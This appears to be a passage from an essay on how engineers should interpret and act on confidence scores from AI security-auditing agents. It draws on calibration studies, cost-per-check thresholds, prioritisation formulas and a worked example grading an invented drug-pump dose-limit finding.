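People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score when they get immediate feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people did a series of trials. In each, they watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and its confidence. They said whether the AI was right and immediately found out the answer. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of the participants never learned the pattern.

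Li and Steyvers describe a person's correction with a formula that uses the logarithm of the odds:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence.

Here, b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. At the start, the average person had b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they took a stated 50% to mean about 65%. Feedback then changed both numbers.

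Engineers should not count on learning this way. The experiment's fifty trials took a few minutes, but checking fifty findings at a day each takes ten working weeks, and by then the auditor may run on a new model. The scores in the experiment were also far more informative than those of real agents. Someone who used them perfectly would have been right 97% of the time, while the confidence of some coding agents barely separates their successes from their failures. Printing a corrected probability in the report makes more sense than leaving the correction to each reader.

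Correcting a probability may not change what people do. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, asked 150 people whether they would cancel an outdoor activity given a forecast of rain, and 175 people whether they would approve a loan given a forecast of repayment. Calibrating the forecasts did not bring decisions noticeably closer to them, and people said they trusted all the real forecasts about equally. But the original forecasts were already off by less than nine percentage points on average, so calibration had little to fix. The experiment doesn't show how people would respond if someone corrected an agent that was 40 points too confident.

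Decisions followed the forecasts more closely when the researchers exaggerated the calibrated numbers. They relied on prospect theory, according to which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. With the researchers' settings, 90% feels like about 79%, so their system displayed a higher number to compensate. An audit report should not do this, because an engineer who multiplies the displayed figures or compares them with outcomes would get the wrong result.

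### Developers and warnings

Studies of developers are closer to an audit, but smaller. In *Closing the Gap*, Steenhoek, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024) watched 17 Microsoft developers run an AI vulnerability scanner on their own projects. The scanner had reached 80% precision on a benchmark, but the developers considered only 18% of the 51 alerts they discussed to be useful. About half the alerts were wrong because the scanner lacked context, such as the fact that a web address came from an internal database that no attacker could edit.

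Each alert had a confidence score, and 44% of the developers' comments about the score described using it to rank alerts by importance. In another 39%, developers were unsure what it meant. Both reactions suggest developers will read "confidence 90%" as "important" unless the report has a separate severity field. Steenhoek and colleagues suggest combining severity and confidence in one score, but that would make it hard to tell a minor problem that is probably real from a severe one that probably isn't.

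False alarms also affect how people treat later findings. Three in ten of the developers said they had lost trust in the scanner after seeing many false alarms. *Cry Wolf* (2020) notes that often more than 95% of the alarms from systems that watch networks for intruders are false, and cites research in which people perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are common. A long list of unlikely findings therefore takes time to review and may also tire reviewers into dismissing a real flaw.

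Readers also react to a label saying who produced something, even when the label tells them nothing about quality. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between two patches for each of four real vulnerabilities. The researchers then told them that a person had written one patch and a language model the other, although models had written both, and let them change their minds. Participants abandoned their choice in 17% of cases when they believed a model had written it, and in 6% when they believed a person had.

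Students accounted for nearly all of the difference. The 14 professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under each label, so few cases that their true rate under either label could be anywhere from about 1% to 24%. The label may not affect professionals, or the study may have been too small to show its effect. A source grade based on a track record is better evidence than "an AI wrote this", but readers could react to it just as automatically. An engineer can guard against this by writing down a judgement of the code before looking at the grade.

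### How financial auditors treat AI output

The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors of company accounts, has started to address this problem. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) distinguishes three risks. The tool's output may be deficient, a person may misuse good output, or the firm's method may fall short of auditing standards even when everyone follows it. In one example of misuse, an auditor uses a tool that summarises any leases it finds in a set of contracts, mistakes the result for a summary of the whole contracts, and misses obligations elsewhere in them. Someone who takes "no dose limit problems found" to mean that a pump is safe makes the same mistake.

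The FRC bases the amount of review on how far the auditor relies on the tool's output. In one of its hypothetical examples, a tool summarises board minutes, and the auditor still reads the minutes. In another, a tool scores contracts for risk, and the auditor tests every contract above a threshold without reviewing each score. The firm therefore has to test the scoring tool more thoroughly before anyone uses it, and auditors can see which warning signs led to each selection. They must also stay alert for signs that the tool has underestimated the risk of contracts below the threshold.

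The regulator accepts a higher risk of errors in a tool's output if the overall risk of a wrong audit is still lower than with the alternatives. Software auditors could use the same standard, though the guidance is based on professional judgement and includes no data on whether auditors who follow it make fewer mistakes.

### When a check is worth its cost

The reader of an audit report can use the same comparison of risks and costs as a rule for each finding. Contrast Security put the cost of triaging the 3,560 findings of a $315 scan at $128,000, or $36 each for half an hour of an engineer's time at $72 an hour.

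Let p be the probability that a finding is real, L the loss that the company would avoid by learning of the flaw and fixing it, and c the cost of a check that always gives the right answer. If the engineer ignores the finding, the expected avoidable loss is p × L. If the engineer checks it, the company pays c and avoids that loss. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

p × L > c, or p > c / L.

If missing a real flaw would lose $10,000 and checking a reported flaw costs $36, the check is worthwhile when the flaw has more than a 0.36% chance of being real. The loss figure should account for the chance that a real flaw never causes harm, and for the cost of fixing it. For example, a 1% chance of a $1 million incident is an expected loss of $10,000, before subtracting the cost of the fix.

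Half an hour may be too little. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, a software company's account of how it handles vulnerability reports from outsiders, puts the time at 30 to 60 minutes of a senior engineer's work. Stenberg puts it at hours to days for curl, and adds that better reports take longer. The threshold rises with the time:

| Time to check | Cost at $72 an hour | Threshold for a $1,000 loss | Threshold for a $10,000 loss | Threshold for a $1 million loss |
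|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $36 | 3.6% | 0.36% | 0.004% |
| 1 hour | $72 | 7.2% | 0.72% | 0.007% |
| 8 hours | $576 | 58% | 5.8% | 0.06% |

Almost any plausible finding is worth checking unless the potential loss is small or the check is slow. If only 1% of Contrast's 3,560 findings were real and each real one would cost $10,000, checking them all would cost $128,000 and avoid $356,000 in losses. The company still might not be able to check them all, because the work would take one engineer most of a year.

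### Spending limited hours

When there are too few hours for every worthwhile check, the engineer should start with the findings that avoid the most expected loss per hour:

priority = p × L / hours needed.

Take four invented findings, and assume that nobody fixes a flaw without checking it first.

| Finding | Probability | Avoidable loss | Hours to check | Expected loss avoided per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
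| A | 90% | $2,000 | 1 | $1,800 |
| B | 60% | $10,000 | 4 | $1,500 |
| C | 20% | $50,000 | 2 | $5,000 |
| D | 5% | $10,000 | 0.5 | $1,000 |

If an engineer has five hours and checks the findings in order of probability, they will check A and B and avoid an expected loss of $7,800. If they rank the findings by expected loss avoided per hour instead, C comes first, even though it is probably false and takes two hours to check, and A comes second. That leaves too little time for B but enough for D. Checking C, A and D takes three and a half hours and avoids an expected loss of $12,300.

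This also answers a question that Kantor and colleagues left open about how to respond to cyberattack warnings. In their example, patch A addresses a high-confidence warning but takes a long time to install, while patch B addresses a medium-confidence warning and is quick to install. Both protect against serious threats. If the warnings are 90% and 60% likely to be right, and the patches take ten hours and one hour, B prevents more expected damage per hour of installation as long as its threat would do more than 15% as much damage as A's.

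The shortage of time also raises the threshold, because time spent on one finding can't be spent on another. If checking the best finding still waiting would avoid $5,000 in losses per hour, a half-hour check of a different finding effectively costs $2,500. For a $10,000 loss, the threshold is then 25%, about seventy times the 0.36% calculated from wages alone.

Fixing flaws takes time too. The applications Contrast monitors have an average of 106 open findings in their own code, according to the company's figures in Markovic (2026), *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*. Teams fix about 3.4 per application per month, so clearing the backlog would take more than two and a half years even if no new findings arrived. A team in this position should count the hours needed to fix a finding as well as to check it.

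The better an agent's probabilities separate real flaws from false alarms, the more they improve the ranking. In the earlier example, where 35% of findings are real, an engineer making 200 half-hour checks on a list of 1,000 would find about 70 real flaws by picking at random, 88 by following scores with an AUROC of 0.58, and 122 with an AUROC of 0.71. Even weak scores are therefore worth having if they take no extra effort to produce.

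### Letting a model check first

A model can do a first review of reports much more cheaply than an engineer. Elastic pays about $2 per report for a system whose decisions matched its engineers' on 85% of 764 past reports. That figure is less impressive if most reports are bad, because a program that rejected every report would agree with people 80% of the time if they rejected 80% of reports. Elastic also gives the system the past acceptance rate for each type of flaw, so that it requires stronger evidence for types whose reports have rarely been accepted. A person still makes the final decision on each report.

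Contrast had less success when it asked Claude to review 523 findings that Claude had produced. The model confirmed 1.1% and left 73% undecided. A panel of three models from different companies confirmed 14.9% and left 57% undecided. Contrast's engineers then found that half of the findings that remained after the panel's vote were false.

Dismissing a real bug does far more harm than checking a false alarm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) tested ways of filtering 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of which were confirmed bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision, it dismissed 11 to 18 of the confirmed bugs (27.5% to 45%). When the model only prepared the relevant code and a conventional analysis tool decided whether the error was possible, the tool dismissed no confirmed bugs and still removed about half or more of the false alarms.

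GPT-5.5's decisions were 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate overall, which amounts to 4 to 11 more correct verdicts. This gain is net of the bugs it missed, so the model removed at most 29 more false alarms. At $36 per false alarm, that saved at most $1,044 of checking. But if each missed bug costs $10,000, the model also allowed at least $110,000 of avoidable losses.

False assurances can also mislead a model. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave AI auditors notes from a conventional code-analysis tool, some of them false. False assurances lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes, while false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. Verifying each claim in a separate request and then showing the auditor which claims had failed raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model, with a smaller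 and uncertain gain for another. A second agent given a design note that a pump's motor controller has its own dose check should test that claim separately before judging the finding.

### The pump finding, graded in full

Consider again the invented finding that a hospital drug pump skips its dose limit check when it retries a command. The agent gives it a 90% chance of being real. The manufacturer has outcomes for 120 of the agent's earlier findings, all on web applications:

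| Probability the agent stated | Findings | Real | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| 60% | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| All | 120 | 60 | 50% |

Findings that this agent graded at 90% have been correct 70% of the time, so the corrected probability is 70%. The log-odds formula above, fitted to this record, has b = −1.23 and w = 0.95, and converts a stated 80% to about 52%. Because there are only 60 findings in the 90% group, chance alone leaves a range of about 58% to 82% around the 70% figure. The record also comes from web applications, and nobody knows how well it applies to pumps.

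The manufacturer next decides whether to spend a day on a simulator run. It estimates that an injured patient and a recall would cost it $1 million. The earlier estimates give a 26% chance that the flaw is real, can occur on a ward and could injure a patient. The run costs $576 and could avoid an expected loss of about $260,000, or more than $32,000 per hour, so the manufacturer puts the run at the top of its list.

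An engineer who had no part in the audit runs the test on the named version, with the two control runs described earlier, and the fault appears. This raises the probability from 70% to 99%, by the earlier calculation. If it had started at 58% or 82%, it would have ended at 98.5% or 99.5%, so the doubts about the agent's record no longer matter.

The manufacturer still has to judge severity separately. In *Prompting the Priorities* (2025), every language model tested tended to rate vulnerabilities as more urgent than the reference decisions did, and Contrast's repeated scans rated the same flaw critical in one run and high in another. The manufacturer therefore asks a clinician who has not seen the agent's "critical" rating. The clinician finds that the ward uses an opioid that, at five times the set rate, could stop a patient's breathing, and an engineer confirms that the pump has no mechanical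 cap. The chance that the dose could injure someone rises from 75% to 95%.

| Part of the grade | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | A retried command reaches the motor without a dose limit check |
| Provenance | Exact software version, model, harness and prompt on file; the agent read the retry routine but not the motor controller |
| Auditor's history | 60 of 120 findings real on web applications; none checked on pumps |
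| Stated probability | 90% |
| Corrected probability | 70% |
| Independent check | Simulator run by an engineer, with two controls; the fault appeared |
| Updated probability | 99% |
| Chance that it can happen on a ward | 50%; nobody has read the network logs |
| Severity | Critical, according to a clinician who had not seen the agent's rating |
| Proposed patch | Not yet tested |
| Action | Warn hospitals, test the patch, ask for the logs |

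The chance that the flaw exists, can occur on a ward and could injure a patient is now 47%. The expected loss is therefore about $470,000, so the manufacturer should act without waiting for the logs, even if testing and distributing a patch costs $100,000. It can immediately tell hospitals to check the running rate after a dropped connection, and test the patch in the simulator. It should still read the logs, because they may show that a patient has already received too much of a drug.

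If the simulator had shown no fault, the probability that the flaw exists would have fallen to 11%, and the probability that all three claims hold to about 5%. The expected loss would still be about $50,000, enough to justify another day's work. Repeating the same run would add little evidence if the set-up was the reason no fault appeared, so the engineer should interrupt the command at a different moment or read the motor controller's code.

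### What each position would have the manufacturer do

Before the simulator run, the three proposals lead to different actions. A manufacturer that receives only verified findings would not hear of the flaw until someone reproduced it. With a separate list of unverified findings, the manufacturer would know about the flaw but have no guidance on whether to test it before the other thirty-nine.

A manufacturer that receives a probability can rank the finding, but correcting the agent's 90% to 70% changes whether engineers should test first. If a fix takes four days and a test takes one, as assumed earlier, testing first saves time on average only when the probability is below 75%. At 90%, engineers would skip the test and immediately patch a routine that handles every dose. At the corrected 70%, testing first is slightly faster, averaging 3.8 days instead of 4.

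Separate grades would give F2. The engineer would be right to respond to the F by checking the evidence instead of relying on the auditor's reputation, but couldn't tell from the 2 whether to test or patch.

Once the run confirms the finding, the manufacturer fixes it whether the grade is "verified", "99% likely" or "F1". A grade is useful mainly for deciding which findings to test, so the best report for this manufacturer would use parts of all three systems: a label for what someone has reproduced, a corrected probability for everything else, and the auditor's record next to it.

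### An experiment on grades

Nobody has yet shown that engineers find more real flaws with a graded report. Testing this would require findings that the researchers already know to be true or false. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) offers a model from security monitoring. Its method injects artificial attacks into the data analysts monitor, then compares the accuracy of their reports under two alert settings, one of which produces fewer irrelevant alerts.

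For audits, researchers could give each engineer the same 40 findings, 14 of them real, and enough time to check eight. Chance would decide which version of the report each engineer receives:

- findings without grades
- a label for verified findings only
- a corrected probability for each finding
- separate grades for the auditor and the finding
- the same probabilities, shuffled among the findings

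The version with shuffled probabilities would show whether engineers follow the numbers or the code. If they did worse with shuffled probabilities than with none, they would be trusting the numbers too much. The main result should be the loss avoided per hour, along with the number of serious flaws missed. Asking engineers how much they trust the report would not be enough, since participants in Nizri and colleagues' study gave similar trust ratings to forecasts that affected their decisions differently.

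The number of engineers the experiment needs depends on how good the grades are. If ungraded findings lead engineers to real flaws in 35% of checks and strong grades raise this to 61%, about seven engineers per version would usually be enough to detect the difference. If weak grades raise it only to 44%, the experiment would need about 58 per version. Both estimates of the number of engineers should be somewhat higher, because one engineer's eight checks are not independent. Elastic's archive of more than 3,300 reports with known outcomes could supply realistic material, although those outcomes are earlier reviewers' decisions, some of which may be wrong.

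A company could run a simpler version during its normal work by hiding the probabilities on a random half of its findings for three months. Its engineers would spend the same number of hours on each half, and the company would compare the real flaws found in each to see whether the probabilities help.
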